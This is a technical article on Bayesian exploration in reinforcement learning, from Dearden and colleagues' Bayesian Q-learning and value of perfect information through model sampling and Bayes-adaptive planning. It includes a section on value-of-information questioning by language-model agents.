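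Neither the mean $\mu$ of this normal distribution nor its precision $\tau$ (one divided by the variance) is known, so the agent needs a joint belief about both. The usual choice is a normal-gamma distribution, which has four parameters:

$$\tau \sim \text{Gamma}(\alpha, \beta), \qquad \mu \mid \tau \sim \text{Normal}\!\left(m, \tfrac{1}{\lambda\tau}\right).$$

Here $m$ is the estimated Q-value, $\lambda$ acts as the number of returns behind the estimate, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how noisy the returns are. The variance of the agent's belief about the Q-value is $\beta/(\lambda(\alpha-1))$. As with Dirichlet counts, updating is simple arithmetic. After a return $y$, the new parameters are

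$$m' = \frac{\lambda m + y}{\lambda + 1}, \quad \lambda' = \lambda + 1, \quad \alpha' = \alpha + \tfrac12, \quad \beta' = \beta + \frac{\lambda(y-m)^2}{2(\lambda+1)}.$$

Under these beliefs, the VPI integral also has a closed form, which a computer can evaluate quickly with a standard statistical function.

The agent never observes $y$. It sees the reward $r$ and the next state $t$, but the rest of the return lies in the future. Dearden and colleagues tried two ways of filling in the rest from what the agent already believes about the best action in $t$.

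In moment updating, the agent imagines a very large number of returns $r + \gamma x$, with each $x$ drawn from its belief about the return from $t$. It then updates as if it had seen one return with the same mean and mean square as this collection. This takes little computation, but it makes the agent overconfident. Suppose that an action always leads to $t$ with no reward, and that the agent is unsure what $t$ is worth, with a standard deviation of 20. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the action's Q-value should have a standard deviation of about 18 until the agent learns more about $t$, however often it takes the action. But moment updating counts each visit as a fresh observation with a standard deviation of 18, so after 100 visits the agent's uncertainty has fallen to about $18/\sqrt{100} = 1.8$. The update has treated uncertainty about the mean return as noise in individual returns. VPI then becomes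 too small, and the agent stops exploring too early. Dearden and colleagues suggest an ad hoc repair, which is to gradually reduce the weight of old observations.

Mixture updating computes, for each possible $x$, the belief that would follow if the return were $r + \gamma x$, then averages these beliefs, weighted by the probability of each $x$. Uncertainty about $x$ therefore carries over into uncertainty about the Q-value. In the same example, if the agent had a prior weight of $\lambda = 1$, its new estimate would be $(m + \gamma x)/2$, and the uncertainty about $x$ alone would give this estimate a standard deviation of 9. The averaged belief is no longer normal-gamma, so the agent replaces it with the closest normal-gamma distribution, which it must find by numerical integration at every step.

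Both versions also treat beliefs about different states and actions as independent, even though the Bellman equation links them. In the 1999 paper, Dearden and colleagues concede that MDPs clearly violate several of the assumptions. Guo, Ho and Singh (2025), in *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process*, raise a more basic objection to this family of methods. Each update treats a target built from the agent's own current estimates as if it were data, so the meaning of the likelihood shifts as the estimates change, and it becomes unclear what quantity the posterior describes. They also question whether such posteriors necessarily concentrate on the true Q-values. A proof by Dearden and colleagues partly addresses this concern for Bayesian Q-learning. It shows that with moment updating, the means converge to the true Q-values and the variances go to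 zero if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

Guo and colleagues instead build the likelihood from the Bellman equation. In the undiscounted problems they study, an action's mean reward must equal its Q-value minus the expected value of the next state. Each observed reward therefore constrains the difference between two unknowns but does not determine their overall level until the agent has explored further. This definition is cleaner, but the resulting posterior has no convenient formula. *Bayesian learning for the stochastic shortest path problem (2026)*, which uses the same construction, notes that computing the probability that a given policy is optimal can be intractable. The alternative is to derive the Q-values from a belief over models.

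### The chain, the loop and the maze

Dearden and colleagues tested Bayesian Q-learning on three tasks. The first two come from earlier work by other researchers, and in both, a learner that stops exploring too soon can get stuck with a suboptimal policy.

The chain is a row of five states. One action moves the agent along the row and gives no reward until the far end, where each repetition gives 10. The other action returns the agent to the start and gives a reward of 2. With probability 0.2, the agent slips and performs the opposite action. Over 1,000 steps, always choosing the first action would earn about 3,680, and always choosing the second would earn about 1,600.

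The loop has two circuits of five steps that share a starting state. One circuit gives a reward of 1 per lap and the other gives 2, so the most an agent can collect in 1,000 steps is 200 on the first and 400 on the second. The better circuit is harder to find because the wrong action anywhere along it sends the agent back to the start.

The maze has 264 states. The agent collects up to three flags and takes them to a goal, where its reward depends on how many it has. It slips sideways with probability 0.1.

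Dearden and colleagues compared VPI with several other ways of choosing actions. Q-value sampling draws one value from the belief about each action and takes the action with the highest draw. IEQL+, by Nicolas Meuleau and Paul Bourgine, adds an exploration bonus that carries over from later states to earlier ones. The table gives the total reward in the second of two phases, as a mean and standard deviation over ten runs. Each phase lasted 1,000 steps in the chain and the loop and 20,000 in the maze.

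| Method | Chain | Loop | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPI, mixture updating | 2417 ± 650 | 340 ± 92 | 1100 ± 135 |
| VPI, moment updating | 2234 ± 444 | 340 ± 92 | 660 ± 488 |
| Q-value sampling, mixture updating | 1307 ± 102 | 237 ± 84 | 122 ± 10 |
| Q-value sampling, moment updating | 1894 ± 365 | 263 ± 51 | 176 ± 12 |
| IEQL+ | 2557 ± 271 | 293 ± 1 | 253 ± 7 |
| Boltzmann exploration | 1623 ± 67 | 200 ± 0 | 1024 ± 88 |

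VPI with mixture updating had the highest average in the loop and the maze, and IEQL+ had the highest in the chain. The paper's introduction calls VPI "uniformly the best approach", which doesn't match the chain result. However, IEQL+'s lead there was 140 points, less than the standard error of the difference, which is over 200.

In the loop problem, VPI's mean reward of 340 and standard deviation of 91.7 are exactly what seven runs at 400 and three at 200 would produce. If that is what happened, VPI found the better circuit in seven runs and then exploited it perfectly, but stayed on the poorer circuit throughout the phase in the other three. IEQL+ had a lower average, but it earned about 293 in every run, which is more than the poorer circuit can yield. It seems to have found the better circuit every time but kept using some of its steps to explore.

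In the maze, VPI's main advantage was that it learned faster. It collected 818 points in the first phase, against 195 for Boltzmann exploration. By the second phase, Boltzmann exploration trailed by only 75 points, about one and a half standard errors. IEQL+ had done very well in the small tasks, but its reward stayed low in the maze.

Mixture updating helped VPI most in the maze. The enormous spread in results under moment updating suggests that some runs settled early on a poor route, as one would expect from an overconfident learner. Mixture updating did not help Q-value sampling, which scored lower with it in all three tasks. Q-value sampling chooses each action with the probability that the agent assigns to that action being the best, regardless of the margin. An action with a 60% chance of being the best is chosen 60% of the time, whether it might be better by 1 point or by 100. With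 wider beliefs, Q-value sampling more often tries actions that could be only slightly better. VPI also takes into account how large the improvement could be.

Dearden and colleagues tuned each method's parameters separately for each task and reported the best settings, so they describe their results as probably somewhat optimistic. Tuning may have favoured their own methods, which have significantly more parameters than IEQL+ or interval estimation. The most important parameter appears to be the prior's variance, and larger variances usually worked better. An agent in a new environment has no previous runs to use in choosing this variance.

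### Noisy trials and starved actions

VPI assumes that the agent learns an action's exact Q-value, but taking the action once gives only a single noisy observation. In the earlier example, the rival with a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 4 had a VPI of 1.15. If a single trial has noise with a standard deviation of 8, that trial's information is worth only about 0.32. The rival's score would fall from 10.15 to 9.32, and the agent would no longer try it.

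Dearden and colleagues acknowledge this optimism and suggest multiplying VPI by a constant, which they left for future work. One constant seems unlikely to suit every case, since an agent usually learns much more from the first trial of an action than from the hundredth. Some optimism may also be useful. The figure of 0.32 is myopic, meaning that it counts only the trial's effect on the next decision. Ten trials might be worth making together even if the first would not be worth making alone, and an agent that valued each trial separately and accurately would never begin. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues regard myopia as the rule's main limitation, because it can give a very limited picture of what an agent might eventually learn from an action.

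The rule can also permanently abandon a good action. Suppose the favourite is worth 10 and a rival is really worth 12, but a few unlucky early trials have left the agent believing the rival is worth 8, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The rival's VPI is then about 0.000004. The agent won't try the rival, so it gets no new observations that could correct its belief. Dearden and colleagues say that VPI "might starve certain actions". Their convergence theorems require the agent to try every action infinitely often, so they don't apply to VPI. The theorems do apply to Q-value sampling with moment updating. For mixture updating, Dearden and colleagues only conjecture that the means converge.

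Their remedy is to add noise to the choice, for example by applying Boltzmann exploration to the scores that already include VPI. At a temperature of 1, the agent would try the rival in the example about 12% of the time and would eventually correct its mistake. But it would try an action that really was worth 8 just as often. Reducing the noise over time limits that waste, but brings back some of the trial and error that VPI was supposed to replace.

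### Deciding whether to question a user

Information can also come from a person. A language-model agent booking a flight may not know how much its user minds a stopover. It can guess, or it can ask and take up some of the user's time. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built an agent that uses Howard's formula to make this choice, replacing the test result with the user's answer. Because the formula is applied to answers the user might actually give, the agent doesn't have to assume perfect information, but it still looks only one question ahead.

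A language model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want and proposes a few questions, each with a fixed set of answers. For each question, it predicts how the user would answer under each of those possibilities, then re-estimates the probabilities given each possible answer. The agent calculates how much each question would raise the expected value of its final decision and subtracts a fixed penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest result if that result is positive, and otherwise it acts.

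This makes the number of questions depend on the reward for a correct answer. In one of the tests, the agent identifies either one of 100 animals, for a reward of 1, or one of 15 diseases, for a reward of 10. A question that raises the chance of a correct answer by three percentage points is worth 0.03 in the animal game and 0.3 in the diagnosis. If each question reduces the agent's total reward by 0.05, the agent should ask it only in the diagnosis. An agent that asks until it is 90% confident would use the same threshold in both tasks. In an example from the paper, such an agent stopped after nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, while the value-of-information agent asked 13 and correctly diagnosed constipation. In an animal game, both agents identified the right animal, but the value-of-information agent stopped at question 8 and the confidence-based agent at question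 17.

Dong and colleagues compared their agent with agents that asked nothing, asked a fixed number of questions, chose when to stop asking, or stopped at a set level of confidence. The score on the guessing task is the total from ten animal games and one diagnosis, minus a penalty for the questions asked. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the results depended on the size of that penalty.

| Cost per question | Best tuned alternative | Value-of-information agent |
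|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

At the highest cost, the best alternative was to ask nothing. The paper's fuller results list lower scores for the same model and task, 7.38 at a cost of 0.01 and 4.05 at 0.05, but the value-of-information agent still comes first at both costs. With GPT-4.1 at a cost of 0.01, the agent scored 14.14, well above the best confidence threshold (11.49) but just below a fixed schedule of 20 questions per animal and 10 per diagnosis (14.40). With a fixed schedule, someone has to find the right number of questions for each cost, and at 0.05 its score fell to 6.00, while the value-of-information agent scored 9.07.

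The advantage was smaller or absent elsewhere. In a task of predicting which of three flights a user would prefer, the agent with GPT-4.1 scored 0.35 at a cost of 0.01, compared with 0.32 for the best alternative, and it asked about half as many questions. In an online shop with vague requests, at a cost of 0.05, it scored 0.52, slightly below the 0.54 from buying without asking.

An agent with accurate probabilities should never expect to do worse than one that asks nothing, since it can always decline to ask. The score of −0.96 therefore suggests errors in the probabilities, unless it was bad luck. Dong and colleagues found that the language models' probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals, and mistakes matter most for diseases. How the agent updates its belief may add to the problem. Under Bayes' rule, the posteriors that could follow a question average out to the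 prior, but a language model's separate estimates need not. Suppose it gives appendicitis a probability of 50% before a question and 80% after either answer. The calculated gain from the question is then $10 \times 0.3 = 3$, although neither answer would change the diagnosis.

An agent that can ask only once needs to look only one question ahead. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) proves this for a robot that receives a possibly unclear instruction and has one round to clarify it. If the robot's probabilities are correct, asking is optimal exactly when the answer reduces the expected loss from the decision by more than the penalty for asking.

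People roughly follow the same logic, though they seem to respond more to whether there is something to find out than to how much knowing it is worth. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, had 118 people imagine, among other situations, a friend asking them to fetch a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. Participants rated how likely they were to ask which one. The rating rose by about 20 points out of 100 when there were two options instead of one, and by about 4 points when a mistake would have serious consequences. A third option made no difference, even though it raises the chance of guessing wrong from a half to two thirds, and the value of perfect information with it.

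Current language models have trouble with the first step, recognizing what would change the decision. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, gave four models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling vehicles or staff, and left out facts that only a simulated user knew. An optimization program calculated each missing fact's worth without using probabilities, as the loss that the safest plan could still suffer if the agent doesn't know whether the fact holds. In a task about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so the fact is worth zero. The price of maltose changes the best blend and has a positive value.

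Tang and colleagues paired many of the valuable facts with worthless ones that sounded similar. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of the four models, learned 52% of the valuable facts and 41% of the worthless ones before submitting its first plan. That plan was impossible to carry out in 58% of tasks, compared with 79% to 98% for the other models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average loss was between 0.03 and 0.26 when they received all the facts at the start, and between 0.60 and 0.98 when they had to ask for them.

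On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked more than 11 questions per task and learned 37% of the valuable facts and 39% of the worthless ones. Tang and colleagues suggest using the optimization program to rank the questions by value, but they did not test this. The ranking would have to account for facts that matter only in combination. In one of their tasks, learning that there is a limit of 25 minutes per ride is worth nothing to an agent that has only the original records, but 0.141 to an agent that has already learned everything else.

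## Estimating action values from sampled models

To use VPI, an agent needs a distribution over each action's Q-value. Dearden and colleagues (1999) derive this distribution from the agent's belief over models. In the two-lever example, the agent can solve both models by value iteration. But a Dirichlet belief covers infinitely many models, so the agent has to work from a sample of them.

### Passing values back without real trials

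When a Q-learning agent first finds a reward at the far end of a corridor, it raises the value of its last move only. Each later trip down the corridor extends the increase back by one square.

*Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, compares two agents in a maze with 47 states where only the goal gives a reward. The first trip took about 1,700 steps, and a Q-learning agent learned one useful move from it. That agent needed about 25 trips to get close to the best route. The second agent needed three, because it also stored each transition it saw and, after every real step, applied the Q-learning update to 50 stored transitions chosen at random. The stored transitions are a simple model, and replaying them carries values back through the maze while the agent is still near the start.

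An agent cannot use a model to discover a reward it has never seen, but it can use one to update the values of the actions that led to a known reward without repeating them. This takes computation, but Dearden and colleagues had already argued in 1998 that acting takes more resources than computing in most applications.

Strens (2000), in *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, gives some idea of how much a model helps. He tested a learner with a single best-guess model and a crude exploration rule on the chain, loop and maze from the 1998 paper. It usually took the action that looked best and sometimes the one it had tried least. This learner did much better than model-free VPI with mixture updating on two of the three tasks. It collected a reward of 2,855 in the first 1,000 steps of the chain, compared with 1,697 for VPI, and 1,508 in the first 20,000 steps of the maze, compared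 with 818. On the loop the two were close, with 314 for the model-based learner and 326 for VPI. The maze comparison is not quite even, because Strens gave his agent some information about which squares were adjacent.

### Naive global sampling

In the most direct method, the agent uses its current counts to form a belief over models. Before each action, it draws $k$ complete models from this belief, solves each one, and records the Q-values. This gives $k$ possible Q-values for every action in every state.

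Parameter independence makes sampling a model easy because the agent can draw each row separately. For the robot's row with counts of 7, 3 and 1, it draws one number from each of three gamma distributions with those parameters, then divides each number by their sum. One draw might give probabilities of 0.58, 0.35 and 0.07. Under the sparse prior, the agent also draws the number of successors and groups those it has never seen into a single "new state" outcome.

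If $q_a^i$ is the Q-value of action $a$ in model $i$ and $w_i$ is that model's weight, the estimates are weighted averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[q_a] \approx \frac{\sum_i w_i\, q_a^i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad \text{VPI}(a) \approx \frac{\sum_i w_i\, \text{Gain}_a(q_a^i)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

All the weights here are 1. Both estimates approach the exact values as $k$ grows. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues consider it a practical advantage that the number of samples determines the amount of computation.

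Small samples are riskier for VPI than for the mean, because VPI often depends on a few unusually good models. Suppose the agent with the two levers gives model A a probability of 0.08, just enough for it to choose the unknown lever when it uses VPI. With 20 sampled models, it needs at least two copies of model A to make the same choice, and it will draw fewer about half the time.

The method is also slow. With 20 models, a run of 1,000 steps requires solving 20,000 MDPs.

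### Importance sampling

One step of experience usually changes the belief only slightly, so yesterday's models are still mostly usable. Importance sampling keeps them and changes their weights. A model's new weight is its old weight times the ratio of its probability under the new belief to its probability under the old one. If the agent has just observed $y$, a reward and a next state, Bayes' rule simplifies the ratio:

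$$\frac{w_i'}{w_i} = \frac{P(M_i \mid y)}{P(M_i)} = \frac{P(y \mid M_i)\,P(M_i)}{P(y)\,P(M_i)} = \frac{P(y \mid M_i)}{P(y)}.$$

The numerator is an entry in the sampled model, and the denominator is the agent's prediction from its counts. Suppose the robot slips to the right, which has a predicted probability of 0.09 given the counts above. A sampled model in which the slip had probability 0.18 doubles in weight, and one in which it had probability 0.03 drops to a third of its weight. Each model's Q-values stay the same, so the agent doesn't need to solve the models again.

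Eventually the old models fit the evidence badly. Dearden and colleagues detect this from the models' total weight, which starts at $k$ and usually falls. When it drops below a threshold $k_{\min}$, the agent draws $k - k_{\min}$ new models from its current belief, gives each a weight of 1, and solves only those. With $k = 50$ and $k_{\min} = 20$, the agent draws 30 new models.

The total weight can stay high even when the agent needs new models. If one model has a weight of 50 and the other 49 have almost none, the total is still 50, so the agent draws no new models. But it is then relying on one model, which gives each action a single Q-value, so every VPI is close to zero and the agent stops exploring. Statisticians often monitor the effective sample size instead, $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$, which would be about 1 in this case.

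### Global sampling with repair

Repair keeps the same $k$ models but edits them to match the new belief. Since each step of experience affects only two rows of the belief, the agent redraws only those two rows in each model. Because the rows are independent, each edited model is a proper draw from the new belief and keeps a weight of 1.

The edit makes some of the model's Q-values out of date. To correct them, Dearden and colleagues run a separate copy of prioritized sweeping in each model. Moore and Atkeson, in *Memory-based Reinforcement Learning*, designed this procedure to spend computation where values are most likely to change. It works as follows:

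1. Put the state whose model has just changed at the top of a queue.
2. Take the top state off the queue and recompute its value with the Bellman equation.
3. Find every state that can lead to it. Give each a priority equal to the size of the change times the probability of that transition, and add it to the queue or move it up.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty or the allotted number of updates runs out.

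If the updates run out before the queue is empty, the Q-values will contain some error, though it may be small. Moore and Atkeson tested a learner that had to steer a rod through a maze, a task with up to 15,000 states. When they raised the limit from 100 updates per real step to 2,000, the learner needed 13,500 steps of experience instead of 14,000.

Ordinary prioritized sweeping uses one best-guess model, which changes little from one step to the next. A row of transition probabilities redrawn from the posterior can change much more. With counts of 7, 3 and 1, the probability of moving ahead has a standard deviation of 0.14, so two successive draws will often differ by 0.2 even when the belief has barely changed. Correcting the action values after a redraw therefore probably takes more updates per model than ordinary prioritized sweeping needs, at least early on.

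Dearden and colleagues compared the three global methods over 700 steps of one run, with the actions fixed in advance. For one state, the estimated means all approached the true value, and the variances approached zero. Fixing the actions makes the estimates easy to compare, but it hides any error that would change what the agent does next.

The lever example shows how such an error can last. Suppose the agent gives model A a probability of 0.08, but none of the 20 models it has drawn is A. It pulls the safe lever and learns nothing. Under naive global sampling, it then draws 20 new models and will soon get enough copies of A to try the unknown lever. Under repair, it redraws only the safe lever's row, so the unknown lever still gives a reward of 1 in every model. Under importance sampling, the safe lever's reward of 5 was certain in every model, so the weights don't change and their total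 never falls. With repair or importance sampling, the agent therefore pulls the safe lever forever because of one unlucky draw. Redrawing all the models occasionally would prevent this with little extra computation.

Strens had the opposite worry, that frequent resampling stops an agent from following one line of exploration for long. He drew a single model and acted on it for many steps. A later section covers this rule.

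### Local sampling

The global methods all store and solve whole models. Local sampling stores a set of $k$ possible Q-values for each state and action, and updates one set at a time. To update the set for action $a$ in state $s$, the agent

1. draws successor probabilities and a mean reward for that pair from its belief,
2. draws one Q-value for every action in every possible next state from the stored sets,
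3. puts these numbers into the Bellman equation, which gives one new Q-value for $a$ in $s$, and
4. repeats this $k$ times and replaces the old set with the results.

Each update carries uncertainty back by only one step, so the agent has to make many updates. Dearden and colleagues suggest ordering them by a rule like prioritized sweeping, starting with the distributions likely to change most.

Like Bayesian Q-learning, step 2 falsely assumes that the Q-values of different states and actions are independent. Suppose two actions both lead to the same state $t$, which is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability. At $\gamma = 0.9$, both actions are worth 0 or both are worth 9, so the better of the two is worth 4.5 on average. If the agent draws the two values independently, at least one of them is 9 three quarters of the time, so the agent overestimates this average as 6.75.

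The independence assumption can also make the agent too confident. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and both states get all their value from what lies beyond the same untested bridge. Their values then rise and fall together, so if each has a standard deviation of 10, their average does too. Sampling the two values independently would reduce the standard deviation of the average to about 7, because high and low draws partly cancel. Dearden and colleagues acknowledge the correlation and hope that discounting will weaken it. That seems more likely for states many steps apart than for neighbours like these.

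### Skewed distributions and smoothing

A set of 20 or 50 sampled values approximates a distribution only coarsely, and VPI depends on the distribution's tails. If no sampled value of a rival action exceeds the mean of the action with the highest mean, the rival's estimated VPI is zero, even if the belief leaves some chance that the rival is better.

Dearden and colleagues expected that the obvious repair, a normal (Gaussian) distribution with the same mean and variance as the samples, would fit poorly because Q-values tend to have a long upper tail. This tail comes from the maximum in the Bellman equation. The optimal policy uses a risky option repeatedly in models where it is good, but chooses something else in models where it is bad. In the lever example, which is an extreme case, the single state is worth 100 in model A and 50 in model B, however small the unknown lever's reward is in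 B.

Kernel smoothing places a small normal curve on each sample and averages the curves, so the estimate can follow a lopsided shape. Narrow curves leave spikes, and wide ones flatten the estimate. Dearden and colleagues set each curve's variance to a quarter of the mean squared distance between samples. That equals half the samples' variance, so the smoothed distribution is about a fifth wider than the samples.

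The table applies the three representations to two made-up sets of 20 samples for a rival action. The agent knows the favourite's value exactly.

| Rival's sampled Q-values | Favourite's value | VPI from raw samples | VPI from Gaussian fit | VPI from kernel smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eighteen at 5, two at 25 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Nineteen at 5, one at −15 | 5.1 | 0 | 1.24 | 1.15 |

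In the upper row, the Gaussian almost removes the 10% chance of a large gain, while kernel smoothing keeps it. In the lower row, one very low sample widens the Gaussian in both directions, which suggests a possible gain that no sampled model supports. The rival, whose mean is 4, therefore scores 5.24, and the agent tries it. Kernel smoothing has nearly the same error, with a score of 5.15.

Dearden and colleagues plotted both kinds of smoothing against real samples after 100, 300 and 700 steps of the run with fixed actions. Early on, when the samples were widely spread and very skewed, the Gaussian fitted very poorly and the kernel estimate was much closer.

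### The trap and the maze

The 1999 experiments used two small grids: an 18-state "trap" domain and a 56-state maze. The agent collects flags, worth 1 each, and carries them to a goal, after which the task restarts. One square in each grid is a trap with a reward of −10. As in the 1998 maze, the agent slips sideways with probability 0.1.

Dearden and colleagues measured the discounted reward the agent received from each point in a run onward, averaged over ten runs. They did not score the learned policy, because an exploring agent seldom follows that policy for long. The baseline was prioritized sweeping with a single best-guess model. It explores optimistically, treating an action as promising until the agent has tried it a set number of times, and they tuned that number for each grid.

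In the trap domain, the Bayesian agents beat the baseline unless they used very few samples. Dearden and colleagues attribute this to caution. The agents began avoiding the trap after a few visits, when its exact value was still uncertain but probably low. An optimistic agent has to keep returning until it reaches its quota of visits.

The graph for this grid is weak evidence about which sampling method is best, because Dearden and colleagues varied the smoothing and priors along with the sampling method. According to the legend, they used naive global sampling with kernel smoothing and Dirichlet priors, importance sampling with no smoothing and sparse priors, and repair with a Gaussian fit and Dirichlet priors.

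The maze gives a clearer comparison. All three global methods earned more than the baseline early in learning, because they explored more widely at first and then avoided the trap better. Naive global sampling earned the most, but took about ten times as much computation as repair. Importance sampling was about twice as fast as naive global sampling, but still roughly five times slower than repair. It converged late, and on some runs it didn't converge at all. The paper doesn't explain these failures, though a sample dominated by one or two models would produce them. Of the three, repair seems to offer the best tradeoff between reward and computation.

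A second maze experiment compared the kinds of smoothing, using only 20 samples to make the differences clearer. Kernel smoothing did very well. Without smoothing, the agent failed to find the best strategy, which was to collect both flags, in two of ten runs. With the Gaussian fit, the agent was still exploring after 1,500 steps, by which time the agents using the other methods had settled. False upside like that in the table's lower row may have contributed, but the agent with kernel smoothing settled despite having almost as much of it.

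Ten runs of each version are too few to show that kernel smoothing reduces failures. Even if none of the smoothed runs failed and two of the unsmoothed runs did, both failures would fall on the unsmoothed version about 24% of the time if the two versions were equally likely to fail. The Bayesian agents' advantage over the baseline is also hard to attribute to VPI, because they had both a belief over models and a different rule for choosing actions. No agent in these tests combined the belief with a simpler rule.

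Results on a grid with 56 states are weak evidence of how well the methods would work with thousands of states, where solving even one model takes much longer. Local sampling might help most there because it avoids solving whole models, but the 1999 paper has no results for it. Dearden and colleagues were still testing it, along with more complex mazes and random MDPs. Dearden's doctoral thesis, *Learning and planning in structured worlds* (2000), took another approach to larger problems. It combined Bayesian exploration with a learner that groups similar situations and reasons about each group in a single step.

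## Planning through future beliefs

VPI measures the value of knowing an action's true Q-value, but a real agent learns only from the results of its actions. An exact calculation works out what the agent would believe after every possible sequence of results, and uses those future beliefs to choose the current action.

### The belief as part of the state

In a Bayes-adaptive MDP, each state is a pair $(s,b)$ made up of the environment's state and the agent's belief. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call such a pair a hyper-state. The actions are the same as before. To find the probability of a result, the agent averages the predictions of its candidate models, weighted by its belief. Once it sees the result, Bayes' rule gives exactly one new belief, $b'$. The environment is unknown, but nothing about this larger process is, so the Bellman equation applies to it:

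$$V^*(s,b) = \max_a \sum_{r,\,s'} P(r,s' \mid s,a,b)\,\big[\,r + \gamma V^*(s',b')\,\big].$$

With Dirichlet counts, the transition probabilities and the updated beliefs are both easy to compute. If the robot's counts for ahead, left and right are 7, 3 and 1, it moves ahead with probability 7/11, and the next hyper-state has counts of 8, 3 and 1. A policy that solves the equation is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected discounted reward under the agent's prior.

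The equation has no term for exploration and doesn't need one. Poupart, Vlassis and colleagues (2006) explain why in *An Analytic Solution to Discrete Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* by replacing $b'$ with $b$ on the right-hand side. The agent then plans as if it will never learn anything, and only exploits its current belief. With $b'$, a result that would lead to better decisions makes $V^*(s',b')$ larger, and the sum already includes that gain.

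The two levers show the difference. With the belief held fixed at 0.3, pulling the unknown lever is worth $3.7 + 0.9 \times 50 = 48.7$, which is less than the 50 from the safe lever. With the belief updated, the same pull is worth

$$3.7 + 0.9\,(0.3 \times 100 + 0.7 \times 50) = 62.2.$$

The extra 13.5 is the value of the information the pull reveals. Ordinary planning includes this value, so the agent doesn't have to define or estimate it separately.

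### The levers solved exactly

The lever problem is easy to solve because one pull of the unknown lever reveals whether model A is correct. The agent's probability for model A starts at 0.3 and can only stay there or jump to 1 or 0. At a discount factor of 0.9, trying the unknown lever is worth 62.2, and never trying it is worth 50. Waiting one step before trying it is worth $5 + 0.9 \times 62.2 = 60.98$, so the agent should try it immediately.

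An agent that knew the model from the start would expect $0.3 \times 100 + 0.7 \times 50 = 65$. The Bayes-optimal agent expects 2.8 less, because with probability 0.7 it pulls a lever once that yields 4 less than the safe one. If the agent gives model A a probability of $p$, trying the lever is worthwhile when $100p + 46(1-p) > 50$, or $p > 4/54$, which is the threshold of 0.074 mentioned earlier.

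Whether exploration pays also depends on how much the future counts. The trial lowers expected immediate reward by 1.3. From the next step on, knowing the model is worth 1.5 per step on average, the same 1.5 that Howard's formula gave for perfect information. The net gain is

$$-1.3 + 1.5\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

which is zero at $\gamma = 1.3/2.8 \approx 0.464$. Below that, the agent should never touch the unknown lever.

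| | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value of trying the unknown lever | 62.2 | 6.49 |
| Exact value of never trying it | 50 | 7.14 |
| VPI rule's score for the unknown lever | 73.15 | 8.44 |
| VPI rule's score for the safe lever | 72.04 | 7.79 |

At $\gamma = 0.3$ the VPI rule gives the wrong choice. The unknown lever's mean Q-value is 6.49, which is the exact value of trying it. Q-values are calculated for optimal play after the first pull, and here the first pull reveals the model, so the mean already includes the benefit of finding out. Adding the lever's VPI of 1.95 counts that benefit twice.

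Assuming optimal play also overestimates the safe lever's mean, at 7.79 instead of 7.14, but only by 0.64. Together, the two errors make the unknown lever look 0.65 better than the safe one when it is actually 0.66 worse.

With these rewards, the VPI rule tries the unknown lever at every discount factor. Even at $\gamma = 0$, when only the current pull counts, the unknown lever scores $3.7 + 1.5 = 5.2$ and the safe lever scores 5. The 1.5 is what the agent would gain by learning the model before it chooses, but it learns the model only after pulling the lever, when no later reward counts.

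### Why exact planning rarely works

In most environments, a single action doesn't reveal everything the agent needs to learn. After each action, the agent might land in any of $|S|$ states, and each one leads to a different belief. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues count $|S|^t$ reachable hyper-states after $t$ steps, before accounting for different choices of action. In the 56-state maze from 1999, four actions and 56 conceivable successors give 224 branches per step, so a tree four steps deep has about 2.5 billion leaves. Four steps is not far enough, because at a discount factor of 0.95, a reward 50 steps away still has about 8% of its full weight.

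Some of these branches merge, because Dirichlet counts don't depend on the order of events. This reduces the number of hyper-states, but the number is still unmanageable. Wang, Lizotte and colleagues (2005) point out in *Bayesian Sparse Sampling for On-line Reward Optimization* that there is no efficient way to guarantee even an approximate solution in general.

The main exception is the bandit problem, named after slot machines. The agent repeatedly picks one of several levers, or arms, and its belief about an arm changes only when it pulls that arm. John Gittins proved in 1979 that the agent can then evaluate each arm separately, by giving it an index:

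$$G = \sup_{\tau \ge 1} \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t r_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t\right]}.$$

Here $\tau$ is a rule for when to stop pulling the arm, and it may depend on the rewards so far. The index is the arm's highest discounted reward per unit of discounted time under any stopping rule. Always pulling the arm with the highest index is Bayes-optimal.

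For the unknown lever, the best stopping rule is to quit after one pull if it pays 1 and to continue forever if it pays 10. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this gives an index of $(0.3 \times 100 + 0.7)/(0.3 \times 10 + 0.7) = 8.30$. The safe lever's index is its payment, so the agent should ignore the unknown lever only if the safe lever pays more than 8.30 a pull. At $\gamma = 0.3$ the unknown lever's index is 4.42, less than the safe lever's 5.

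An index can include the value of information because an arm doesn't change while the agent isn't pulling it. This fails in an MDP, where an action such as moving left changes where the agent is, and so which experiments it can run next. Wang and colleagues say the requirement that arms be independent has kept the method from being widely applied in reinforcement learning.

### Solving for all beliefs in advance

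For other problems, one option is to plan before the agent starts. Poupart and colleagues found a formula that makes this possible in small environments.

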